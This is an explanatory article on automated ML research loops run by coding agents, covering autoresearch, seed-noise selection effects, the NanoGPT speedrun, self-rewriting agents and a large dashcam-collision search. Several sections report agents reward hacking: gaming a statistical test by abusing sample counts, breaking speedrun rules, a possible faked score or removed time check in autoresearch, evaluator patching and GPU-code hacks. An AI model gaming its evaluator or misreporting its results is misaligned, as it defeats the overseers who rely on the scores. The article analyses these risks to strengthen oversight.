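# Automated AI research by coding agents: how reliable the loops are and where human oversight is needed

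## How an autonomous experiment loop works

In an autonomous experiment loop, a language model does machine-learning research by deciding which experiments to try and running them. It changes the code that trains another model, runs the training, checks the score, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. A person writes the instructions at the start and reads the log at the end, perhaps a hundred experiments later. Such loops multiplied in 2026 after Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public version that runs overnight on one graphics processor. How trustworthy the results are depends a good deal on design details that seem minor, such as which data are used to compute the score and how many times each experiment is run.

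The model in such a loop is a coding agent, a language model that can edit files, run commands and act on the output over many steps. For example, it can lower the learning rate in a training script, start the script, and fix the error when it crashes. A language model alone only produces text, so ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, runs its commands and returns the output. Anthropic defines the scaffold as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Claude Code and Codex are two widely used scaffolds.

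### One pass through the loop

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) sets out its experiment loop line by line. A single agent worked on designing an image-recognition network under a constraint that ruled out the standard recipes. It ran roughly a hundred experiments in about ten weeks, using some 2,400 hours of GPU time. Each pass went as follows.

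1. The agent reads the log of earlier experiments. From the second phase of the project it could also search the literature.
2. It proposes one change and writes down the reason for it.
3. It edits the code and checks that the new version stays within the limits on model size and compute.
4. It enters the planned experiment in the log.
5. It submits the training job and ends its turn. A signal restarts it when the job has finished.
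6. It reads the score from the training output and logs it, with the difference from the best version so far (the "champion") and a short interpretation.
7. If the score beats the champion's, the agent saves the change and the new code becomes the champion. If not, it restores the old code. The log entry stays in both cases.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which presents eight research tasks for agents, expresses the same cycle in symbols. At iteration *t*, the agent turns a hypothesis into a code modification *m*ₜ and applies it to the existing code *C*ₜ₋₁, so that *C*ₜ = *C*ₜ₋₁ ⊕ *m*ₜ. The keep-or-revert rule adds that the next iteration starts from *C*ₜ₋₁ again if *C*ₜ does not beat the champion.

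Each pass is limited to one change because when an agent changes several things at once, nobody can tell which of them affected the score. The log is needed because, over a long run, agents lose track of what they have tried and propose old ideas in slightly different words. EuroPython's *Why Coding Agents Fail at ML (and How to Fix It)* (2026) describes both problems and recommends having a conventional program do the bookkeeping, leaving only the ideas and the code to the agent.

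A less obvious drawback of the keep-or-revert step is that it makes the procedure a greedy hill-climb, in which the agent keeps any change that improves the result and never one that worsens it. The agent therefore discards changes that hurt on their own but would help alongside a second change, before it tries the second. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of their agent's preference for small, safe proposals to this rule. Their evidence is one run of one agent, but the argument applies to any loop with the same rule.

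### What people fix beforehand

Before the agent starts, someone must set the goal, the evaluator (the code that scores each experiment), the files the agent may edit, the budget and the stopping rule. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models, describes a tightly specified case. The goal was to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A rulebook defined what the agents could edit, and the dataset was read-only. To claim a record, an agent had to start a script that ran its training recipe eight times, with random seeds the agent could not change. A frozen checking program then accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859, a threshold that luck alone would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

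Some of those rules fix a problem from earlier runs, in which agents abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A simpler example would be an agent that copies the test answers into its code. The instructions in *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a loop that searches for interpretable prediction models, warn the agent against memorizing test answers.

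Stopping rules vary the most. Fortune (2026) lists a stopping criterion as one of the loop's basic parts, but the *Agentic-imodels* prompt has the agent continue until someone stops it manually. Safdar and Saadeldin ended their project when the gains had levelled off, after eighteen experiments in its final phase.

Their record also shows how much human direction an "autonomous" run can involve. People intervened seven times after the first brief. They stopped the agent from repeatedly checking the job queue, gave it access to the literature, moved it to harder datasets, and told it to look for structural ideas when progress stalled. Safdar and Saadeldin count all of this as strategic and credit every tactical decision to the agent. That is generous in at least one case, because before the last phase they gave the agent five example directions, and the experiments that followed included adaptations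 of all five, as they acknowledge.

### What the score measures

A loop nearly always optimizes a proxy metric, a stand-in for what the researcher wants. For example, loss after five minutes of training may stand in for the quality of a model that will train for weeks. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that most fully closed loops optimize an internal metric of this sort. It lists telling when such a metric stops tracking scientific validity as an open problem.

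One test of a proxy is whether its gains transfer, meaning that they hold up on other data, on larger models or in a production system. For example, a learning-rate schedule fails to transfer if it helps a small network but does nothing for one ten times the size. Safdar and Saadeldin saw choices from small experiments carry over into larger ones where they no longer fitted, and they told the agent to re-tune its training recipe when they raised the size limit.

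Validation data are examples that the model does not train on and that the evaluator uses to score each experiment, such as 1,000 labelled photographs that the agent's classifier has to sort after every change. Because the loop chooses changes by their validation score, the search gradually fits the validation data. Held-out data play no part in the search. They could be a second set of photographs that nobody touches until the agent has finished. Shin (2026) added a final test on held-out data to an agent loop that looked for better ways to combine economic forecasts, to separate robust improvements from ones that hold only in one sample. Choosing the best of many results on a test set turns it into validation data, as happens with FML-bench's main performance measure, which is the best test-set result across all of an agent's iterations.

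Results also vary with the seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Training the same script with two different seeds might give losses of 3.279 and 3.281. This variation is called seed noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of 3.4 percentage points on its 1,000-item benchmark, which is typical for a test of that size. Retraining with a new seed produced roughly twice as much variation, which the project had been treating as zero until it was measured.

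### The selection effect

Suppose an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect and trains each version once. The scores will still differ because of seed noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of the 100 will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations better than the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the agent would log a gain of about 0.0025 even though none of the changes helped. That noise level is realistic, since Prime Intellect's margin for eight runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 for a single run.

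The selection effect is the inflation that comes from reporting the best of many noisy scores. The expected inflation, or phantom gain, is κσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the seed noise and κ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives κ as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

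| Worthless changes tested once each | Expected best, in standard deviations | Apparent gain if seed noise is 0.001 | "Improvements" a keep-if-better loop accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.0010 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.0018 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0025 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0032 | 6.5 |

The last column assumes that the loop stores the champion's score and compares each new score with it. If no change has any effect, the *k*-th score in the sequence is the highest so far with probability 1/*k*. A baseline run followed by 100 changes therefore produces, on average, 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2, accepted changes. These look like steady progress on a chart, and the agent will have written down a reason for each one. The number of accepted changes is a poor guide to progress in real loops as well. A comparison of several OpenAI models in one such loop, *research loops*, found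 that a higher acceptance rate did not necessarily bring a lower loss.

The loop can accept harmful changes in the same way. A change that makes the true score worse by 0.001 will look like an improvement in about one in six comparisons if the noise in the measured difference is also 0.001. The measurement error in those cases averages 1.53 times the noise by Hu and Tang's formula, so the log shows an average gain of about 0.0005 when the model has actually lost 0.001. The next change then builds on the damaged version. If every comparison uses fresh measurements, nothing stops these losses from accumulating, even though each accepted change measured as an improvement.

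When a loop stores the old score, a champion that scored well by luck is hard to beat, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. Lock-in slows the build-up of errors, which is why the numbers in the table grow so slowly between 100 and 1,000 changes, but it may also lead the loop to reject small, real gains. Hu and Tang could not determine from their experiments how much improvement is lost this way.

Hu and Tang measured the inflation directly. Small Qwen models, an open family from Alibaba, rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions, and the loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small validation set. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 held-out items. The loop's own score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 validation items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the loop's own score rose 12.5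 points with 16 validation items, while held-out accuracy, if anything, fell slightly. Some gains were real, including 14 to 24 points on question classification. The same mechanism applies to training loops, but the percentages should not be carried over to them, because the noise here came mostly from having few test items rather than from training seeds, and the agents were rewriting instructions rather than code.

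When Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used, the average bias disappeared. The typical error of the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to confirm a gain of two or three points.

*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a self-improving system for detecting medical deepfakes, gives a clear example of a configuration that ranked first because of a lucky random seed. It scored 87.0, but two more runs with new seeds scored 76.5 and 74.5. The average of the three runs was 79.3, no better than the control that did no learning. Another configuration with a lower top score averaged 84.0 over two runs and stayed ahead of the control.

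The risk of mistaking seed noise for a real gain grows as the loop continues. *Rehearse* (2026) analyses the logs of an existing system, AutoSOTA, in which 70% of the agents' changes improved the metric in the first two iterations, but only 43% did from the sixth onward. Among the changes that worked, the average improvement shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%. Seed noise does not shrink with the improvements, so a single run that is enough to confirm an early gain is often not enough to confirm a late one. Some loops therefore rerun their best candidates on new seeds before accepting a gain as real, as *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) does for spacecraft control.

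### Three kinds of task

People use "AI research" for tasks that differ in how much an evaluator can judge. The easiest to automate is improving a score on a fixed metric, as in Prime Intellect's speedrun. The target is known in advance and a program can check the result. The main worries are noise, reward hacking and whether the improvements transfer to other settings.

Inventing a method takes more than improving a score. A score can show that a new training technique works in the setting where the agent tried it, but somebody still has to judge whether the technique is new and whether it works elsewhere. In the speedrun, the best agent closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, yet none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

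An open research question has no metric for an agent to optimize. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent cannot use hill-climbing to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question, or recognize that an approach has failed. AI Engineer's *autoresearch and automated experimentation* similarly distinguishes between making a better artifact, finding a repeatable relationship, and explaining why the relationship holds. A loop can produce a better artifact without doing either of the other two.

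### History before 2025

Automated search is older than language-model agents. By 2012 researchers were using random and Bayesian search to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that must be fixed before training. From 2017 neural architecture search did the same for the structure of the network. These methods, known as AutoML, needed a person to define the space of options first. They also tended to pick changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, as Fortune notes, whereas an agent can read papers and form a hypothesis. In 2024 the company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, which generated ideas, ran experiments and drafted papers using hand-made templates. Two benchmarks appeared the same year: MLE-bench, built from 75 Kaggle machine-learning competitions, and RE-Bench, which compared agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems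 under time limits. Scores from that period come from much weaker agents than those of 2026. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the length of the longest tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours by the spring of 2026.

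## Karpathy's autoresearch and the loops built on it

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, published autoresearch in March 2026. The repository lets a coding agent improve the training of a small language model on a single GPU. It consists mainly of three files. `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the evaluator. The agent may edit only `train.py`, which contains the model, optimizer and training loop and is about 630 lines long, according to Garry's List. `program.md` contains plain-text instructions that the human writes and revises.

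Every experiment trains a model for five minutes, not counting start-up and compilation, and then reports its validation bits per byte:

bits per byte = (1/*B*) × Σ −log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token (a word or part of a word) of the validation text, and *B* is the length of that text in bytes. Lower scores are better. A model that guessed every byte at random would score 8, and the agent's starting script scores about 0.99. The more usual measure, loss per token, depends on how a program splits the text into tokens. With longer tokens, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token rises even if it predicts the text equally well. Dividing by bytes removes this effect.

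The agent may not change the data loading, install packages or alter the evaluation, as techntrek (2026) explains. Together with the time limit, these restrictions close off several ways of improving the score without improving the training:

- An agent that could edit the evaluator could score the model on easier text. If it could edit the data preparation, it could put the validation text into the training data.
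- An agent that could install packages could bring in somebody else's faster code, and nobody could tell whether a gain came from its own idea or from the new software.
- Without a time limit, the agent could lower the loss just by training for longer. With one, a larger model has to make up for the training steps it costs.

The protection is incomplete because the code that stops training after five minutes and prints the score is in `train.py`. An agent that ignored its instructions could remove the time check or print a false score. Autoresearch has nothing like the frozen checking program in Prime Intellect's speedrun.

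### What the agent found

Karpathy's progress chart, which Garry's List reproduces, covers 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. If none of the changes had had any effect, the agent would still have kept about four by chance, so luck does not explain most of the 15. The first change halved the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) so that more updates fitted into the five minutes. Most of the others also adjusted a number, such as a learning rate or the length of the warm-up.

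Karpathy got the better-known result from a private version of autoresearch, which he ran for about two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, his project for training small language models. Fortune and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) both report about 700 experiments and 20 kept changes. That is a rate of 2.9%, compared with 18% in the 83-experiment run. Karpathy had already tuned this model carefully by hand, which probably explains part of the difference.

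He then tested the changes together on a 24-layer model. nanochat's leaderboard measures how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests called CORE. The changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, an average saving of about one second for each of the 700 experiments.

The improvement is very unlikely to be noise. Karpathy trained the new version five times and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2. Seven runs of the previous version had averaged 0.2571, ranging from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of them scored below GPT-2. If the new runs vary as much as the old ones did, the difference between the averages is nearly four standard errors. The new version also used about 8% less text per parameter. It is less clear which of the twenty changes caused the improvement. According to gu-log, the gains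 were additive, but the leaderboard run tested only all the changes together.

The restrictions also exclude some of the best ideas. Five days before this record, switching to a different training dataset, which a human contributor had suggested, cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, according to nanochat. An agent that isn't allowed to change the data could not have found this improvement.

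### The five-minute limit

Because each run has a fixed budget of five minutes, the results depend on the GPU. A slower card completes fewer training steps in that time, which favours smaller models and smaller batches. The best script on an H100 may therefore not be the best on another card, and scores from different machines are not comparable.

The limit may also favour changes that help only early in training. A setting that speeds up the first five minutes would pass the test even if it led to a worse model after two hours, and a setting that helps only after an hour would be rejected. For example, the agent halved the batch size from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that a 26-layer model trained better with a batch size of about a million. The 524,000 figure came from tuning a 12-layer model, and larger models train better with larger batches, so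 copying the agent's setting into the 26-layer model would probably have made it worse. Karpathy now computes the batch size from the model's depth, and nanochat accepts only changes that work at every depth.

The 24-layer result shows that a set of changes can carry over to a larger model and a longer run. But it covers only one doubling of depth in one codebase, so it provides little evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

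### Is it just hyperparameter search?

A conventional optimizer could have found most of the changes on Karpathy's chart by tuning a list of numbers, which leads to the objection that autoresearch is hyperparameter search under a new name. The usual reply is that the agent can edit any line of the code. In the two-day run, for example, it found that the attention mechanism lacked a scaling factor and that some embeddings had no regularization (The Bitcoin Street Journal, *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch*, 2026). A conventional optimizer can tune a scaling factor only after somebody has added one to the code.

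Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the objection on the autoresearch task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They automatically extracted 14 settings from `train.py`, chose a range for each, and gave every method three runs with 24 hours of training time each. The conventional methods included TPE, which models which settings are common among good results and rare among bad ones, and CMA-ES, which draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and moves it towards the better results. The language models either chose values for the same 14 settings or rewrote the whole script.

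| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte (mean) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | any code in `train.py` | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | any code in `train.py` | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
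| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

When the language model could change only the 14 settings, it did worse than random search. It kept trying values close to the starting ones and barely improved on the starting score of 0.991. Letting it edit the code helped a lot, but even then the stronger model only matched TPE. The 0.0002 difference that Ferreira and colleagues describe as falling short is meaningless, because the runs vary by ten times as much. The comparison also leaves out the time the language models spent generating their answers, which makes TPE the faster choice in practice.

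The hybrid in the last row did best. CMA-ES ran the search. In 30% of the trials, the language model received CMA-ES's current state and proposed settings, and could override those settings. In one case, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 sequences and the language model changed it to 64, which suits the hardware better. When the language model could override settings in 80% of the trials, the hybrid with Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone.

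These results probably understate what current agents can do. The language models could not read papers or use tools, each attempt was a single response with no chance to investigate or debug, and Opus 4.6 is several generations old. Still, this is the best controlled evidence on autoresearch itself, and it mostly supports the objection. On a task this small, being free to edit code gave no measurable advantage over tuning 14 numbers well.

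Other evidence suggests that agents make little use of that freedom. *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by Intology, gave Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch training problems that people had already worked on. The agents recovered 9.3% of the human progress and spent most of their compute on tuning hyperparameters. Claude Code and autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex but tended not to implement them. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues the opposite, based on a much larger campaign on collision detection.

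### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small GPT model efficiently. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a track in which the model and data are fixed, and competitors may change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initialization and some hyperparameters. The optimizer is the algorithm that updates the model's weights, so competitors can try new algorithms as well as tune hyperparameters.

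Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked on the speedrun for about two weeks in spring 2026. The public record at the start was 3,225 training steps, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. Claude Code reduced this to 2,930 and Codex to 2,950, while the best human entry had meanwhile reached 2,990. The agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, and people intervened around 100 times. Many of these were only checks on progress, but others corrected rule-breaking, moved an agent off a method it was stuck on, or restarted it.

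Much of the progress came from other people's ideas. Claude Code's final recipe was built around Contra-Muon, an optimizer variant that a human competitor had posted publicly. The agent found Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect restarted the agent after it stopped working, and the new session looked at the latest public entries. In a separate phase, ideas had to pass a novelty check before the agents could test them, and none of the ideas that passed improved on the baseline.

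The agents also rarely removed components. When Prime Intellect had them take components out one at a time and re-tune some settings, Claude Code's record improved by about 20 steps, because some components had been hurting performance. The agents also discarded good ideas, sometimes rejecting a new optimizer after a poor result without having re-tuned the learning rate for it.

Prime Intellect cut off internet access for the 153 runs in August so that the agents could not copy from other competitors. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, cut the step count from 3,290 to 2,726 in almost nine days, compared with a human record of 2,600. Nearly all the agents had similar ideas, and the better ones differed mainly in how they ran experiments. They repeated borderline results on three seeds, retested old failures after the recipe had changed, and dropped components that had stopped helping. Greedy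 hill-climbing rejects any change that makes the result worse alone, so Fable 5 also tested such changes in pairs, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

Many of the agents also worked out how to make their comparisons more precise. In at least 42 runs, agents found that the loss varies slightly even when the seed stays the same, because GPU computation is not fully deterministic. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can detect smaller differences between two recipes by running both on the same seed, without using more compute.

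So the hyperparameter objection fits the speedrun less well than autoresearch. The speedrun agents implemented and combined optimizer techniques, which a search over a fixed list of numbers cannot do, even if none of the techniques was fundamentally new.

### Loops that rewrite the agent

In autoresearch, the agent improves a training script but does not change itself. Some later loops apply the same procedure to the agent's own scaffold, including its search strategy, but leave the underlying language model unchanged.

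The forerunner is the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Real agents can't produce such proofs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The initial coding agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, an agent read the logs of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The modified agent then attempted a set of programming tasks. The agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, rose from 20% to 50%.

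The system keeps every working version in an archive and sometimes builds on a weaker one, which avoids greedy hill-climbing. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents. Results were worse when the experimenters either removed the archive or had the original agent write all the modifications.

Results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, show why scores from the search need an independent check. The agent improved from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports a mismatch between coding scores and the ability to self-improve, and proposes judging an agent by how well its descendants perform.

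AIDE², a system from the company Weco, applies the idea to research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve code for machine learning, optimization problems and agent design, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code. The inner agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop accepts a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions do better on hidden data.

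Self-modification needs this separate test because a rewrite can change how the agent uses its score. For example, a rewrite might make the agent choose whichever solution has the highest public score, even if that score came from luck. The agent's public scores would rise while it got worse at research, and if the loop accepted the rewrite, all later versions would build on it. Across three runs of AIDE², about a quarter of the rewrites that failed the hidden test had beaten the current agent on the public score.

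Over eight days, the main run accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites and raised the hidden grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. After so many comparisons, the hidden grade had become part of the search, so Srikanth and colleagues also used four benchmarks that the search had not used.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
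|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-bench (research tasks) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beats the agent the loop started from. Its lead over the production agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-bench, the difference between the two is within the margin of error. The weather result comes from three runs on a single task.

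People still need to read what such a loop accepts. The final agent has a feature that penalizes suspiciously lucky scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs, it had never changed a decision. Another feature patches one task's scoring script, which had failed every test case whenever a single case crashed. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair, and it seems to be one. But an agent that can repair its evaluator can also manipulate it, and a higher grade on that task may partly reflect the patch rather than better research.

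Reward hacking fell during the run, although the loop did not select against it. The test took GPU code that looked fast in isolation and counted it as a hack if it crashed in real training or kept less than half of its speed-up there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one. The production agent's rate was 39%, which is only three more cases out of 38 than the final agent's.

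It is still unclear whether improved agents are better at making further improvements. In the main run, the production agent wrote all the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then let one of the improved agents run the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, and they call the result inconclusive.

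## How 10,469 experiments on one task converged

In autoresearch and the speedrun, agents start from a working language model and mostly adjust settings or swap optimizer techniques. Xiaoyi Li's *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (March 2026) covers a longer search in which the agents also chose the type of network. Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 27 days looking for the best way to recognize collisions in dashcam video. Li concludes that the agents did genuine architecture search, and fits a curve to show how fast they approached the best possible score. Few public records of agent research are as large, but the evidence for both conclusions is weaker than one would expect from 10,469 experiments.

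The videos come from Nexar, a dashcam company. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes 1,500 clips of about 40 seconds, half of which show a collision or near-collision. Every design in Li's search combined a backbone with an encoder. The backbone is a large pretrained network that turns each frame into a list of numbers. The encoder, the only part the experiments trained, is a smaller network that reads those numbers in sequence. Including the choices of loss function, pooling method and training settings, there were 108,000 discrete combinations, and the agents tried 2.4% of them.

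In each cycle, an agent received the 20 best designs so far, a summary of recent experiments and the last ten failures, and proposed three to five ideas. Software expanded some ideas into sweeps over several settings. The campaign produced 42,042 proposals, a quarter of which ran. It had up to 16 H100 GPUs and used 3,227 GPU-hours for training, about 31% of what was available. Scheduling gaps, feature extraction and evaluation accounted for the rest. The language models cost about $2,000.

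Li also built Orze, the orchestration tool. The free version schedules experiments, and a paid version adds the autonomous research agents, so Li has a commercial interest in showing that such agents do more than tune settings.

### Four bugs

When an experiment crashed, the software gave the error message to a language model, which diagnosed the fault, patched the code and put the experiment back in the queue. The model attempted 64 repairs, and 52 worked on the first try. Typical repairs handled a missing file or reduced the batch size when a GPU ran out of memory.

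Four more serious faults produced no error message. They lasted until the final third of the campaign.

| Fixed | Fault | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | The evaluator loaded the wrong data split, so 8,730 experiments had scores from a contaminated test set | 0.8478 before the fix |
| 26 February | The code ignored the setting for focal loss, which gives difficult clips more weight | 0.8851 after the fix |
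| 27 February | The code averaged all frames even when the design specified attention pooling, which weights them | 0.8962 after the fix |
| 27 February | The evaluator processed clips differently from the training code | 0.9245 at the end |

In the discussion of limitations, Li credits "human debugging" with resolving three bugs that had silently misconfigured about 8,975 experiments, though the appendix does not name who found them. According to Li, the agents write an experiment's specification but cannot verify that the code carries it out. For most of the campaign, they were proposing values for settings that had no effect.

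A simple check would have caught two of the four. It trains the same design twice with the same seed, once with focal loss and once without, and tests whether the results differ by more than the small variation between identical runs. Li recommends building such automatic tests into future systems. Later versions of Orze list "sealed eval protection" as a feature, but sealing an evaluator would not help if it loaded the wrong data from the start.

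Li acknowledges that most of the improvement over the full campaign came from these fixes. Their exact share is uncertain because the agents kept searching between fixes, and the rise to 0.9245 includes the agents' work after the last fix.

### What the scores measure

The score is average precision (AP), which measures how well a model ranks clips by danger:

AP = Σ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) *P*ₙ

Here *P*ₙ is the share of clips scored above the *n*-th threshold that contain a collision, and *R*ₙ is the share of all collision clips that score above that threshold. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 on this dataset because half the clips are positive.

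Li describes an 80/10/10 split, which would leave 150 clips for validation, but the actual split was 1,184 for training, 177 for validation and 139 for testing. With 177 clips, the standard error is roughly 0.02 for a score of 0.92 and roughly 0.01 for a score of 0.985, based on the usual formula for a closely related measure, the area under the ROC curve. The five best designs scored between 0.9054 and 0.9245, so their order is uncertain. The search also used these clips to choose among thousands of runs, which adds a selection effect. Li reports a rank correlation of 0.71 between validation and test results, so the design that ranks first in validation may well not rank first in testing.

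The reported scores are also hard to reconcile. Li gives 0.9245 as the best validation score across all 10,469 experiments. But in the convergence analysis, after 50 experiments, the agents reach 0.985 and a random search reaches 0.965, both above the reported best.

Li does not explain this. The most likely reason is that the two sets of scores come from different data. The list of bugs describes the scores leading up to 0.9245 as test-set results, so 0.9245 may come from the 139 test clips and the higher numbers from the validation clips. If so, the validation scores are about 0.06 too high. Even 0.9245 could be inflated if it is the best of many test scores.

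Nexar's public competition has a separate test set that could have settled the question. Its 1,344 clips stop 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds before the event, so a model has to predict the collision without seeing it. The official score averages the AP at these three times. Li promises a result on this test "when available", but the paper does not contain one. Li describes the task as sorting clips into collision and no collision and mentions no cut-off before the event, so Li's task may also be easier than the competition's.

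*BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025), by Nexar's own researchers, reports both kinds of score. Their full design scored 0.939 in a comparison of components, but their public model scored 0.86 on the 1,344 clips. Li's 0.9245 therefore cannot be read as an improvement on their work.

### Architecture and ingenuity

To test whether the agents were only tuning hyperparameters, Li grouped 838 experiments from after the bug fixes into 12 combinations of backbone and encoder. The share of variance that these groups explain is

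η² = variation between group averages / total variation

and it came to 94%. The other 6% came from differences within a group, such as the learning rate.

This shows that choosing the right architecture mattered far more than tuning it. It is little evidence of how clever the agents were, because the share of variance explained by architecture depends mainly on which options were available. One of the image backbones, the smaller DINOv3, never scored above 0.556, which is close to chance, while V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video, reached 0.9245. Even a random search that tried both would find that architecture explains much of the variance.

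Li's second dataset, of dashcam clips from FedEx vehicles, shows this. Architecture explained 75% of the variance across 31 designs, all of them random. That figure is inflated, because the published test statistics imply that Li fitted about 16 architecture terms to 31 results, and a model with that many terms would explain about half the variance in pure noise.

The 94% also depends on how often the agents used each combination. When Li took ten experiments from each group, the share fell to 50%. Nearly all of the effect comes from the backbone. Among the 2,039 experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%.

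The winning design combined V-JEPA 2 with an encoder called Zipformer, and Li claims that no human had proposed it. The exact pairing may be new, but Goldshmidt and colleagues had already used V-JEPA 2 on the same Nexar videos in October 2025. The agents first proposed V-JEPA 2 on 17 February, after ten days with backbones made for still images, and the encoder they added to it made little difference.

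A better example of originality is a design that joined the outputs of three backbones. It was not among the initial options, and the agents arrived at it by comparing how each backbone had performed. They generated over 50 variants, and the best ranked tenth with a score of 0.9010.

So the hyperparameter objection applies less to this campaign than to autoresearch, but most of the agents' architectural work was choosing from a list.

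### The convergence curve

Li models the best score after *N* experiments as

best score = *a* − *b*·*N*^(−*c*)

where *a* is the limit that the search approaches, *b* sets the size of the initial gap, and *c* determines how fast the gap closes. To halve the gap, the number of experiments has to grow by a factor *k* such that *k*^(−*c*) = 1/2, which gives *k* = 2^(1/*c*).

| Search | *c* | Factor needed to halve the gap |
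|---|---|---|
| Agents, full campaign | 0.34 | 7.7 |
| Agents, after the last bug fix | 0.11 | 545 |
| Random designs, trained from scratch | 0.77 | 2.5 |
| Agents' results in random order | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| TPE choosing among the agents' results | 1.12 | 1.9 |

If the gap is 0.01 after 50 experiments, a search with *c* = 0.77 needs about 123 experiments in total to reduce it to 0.005. With *c* = 0.11, it needs about 27,000, which would take about 8,400 GPU-hours at this campaign's average GPU time per experiment.

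The drop from 0.34 to 0.11 shows how much better the bug fixes had made the agents look. The curve also fits the full campaign poorly (R² = 0.47), because the best score stayed flat for long periods and jumped when somebody repaired the code.

Each curve approaches its own limit, so a higher *c* does not by itself make a search better. Random search approaches its limit faster, but Li puts that limit at 0.976, compared with 0.994 for the agents.

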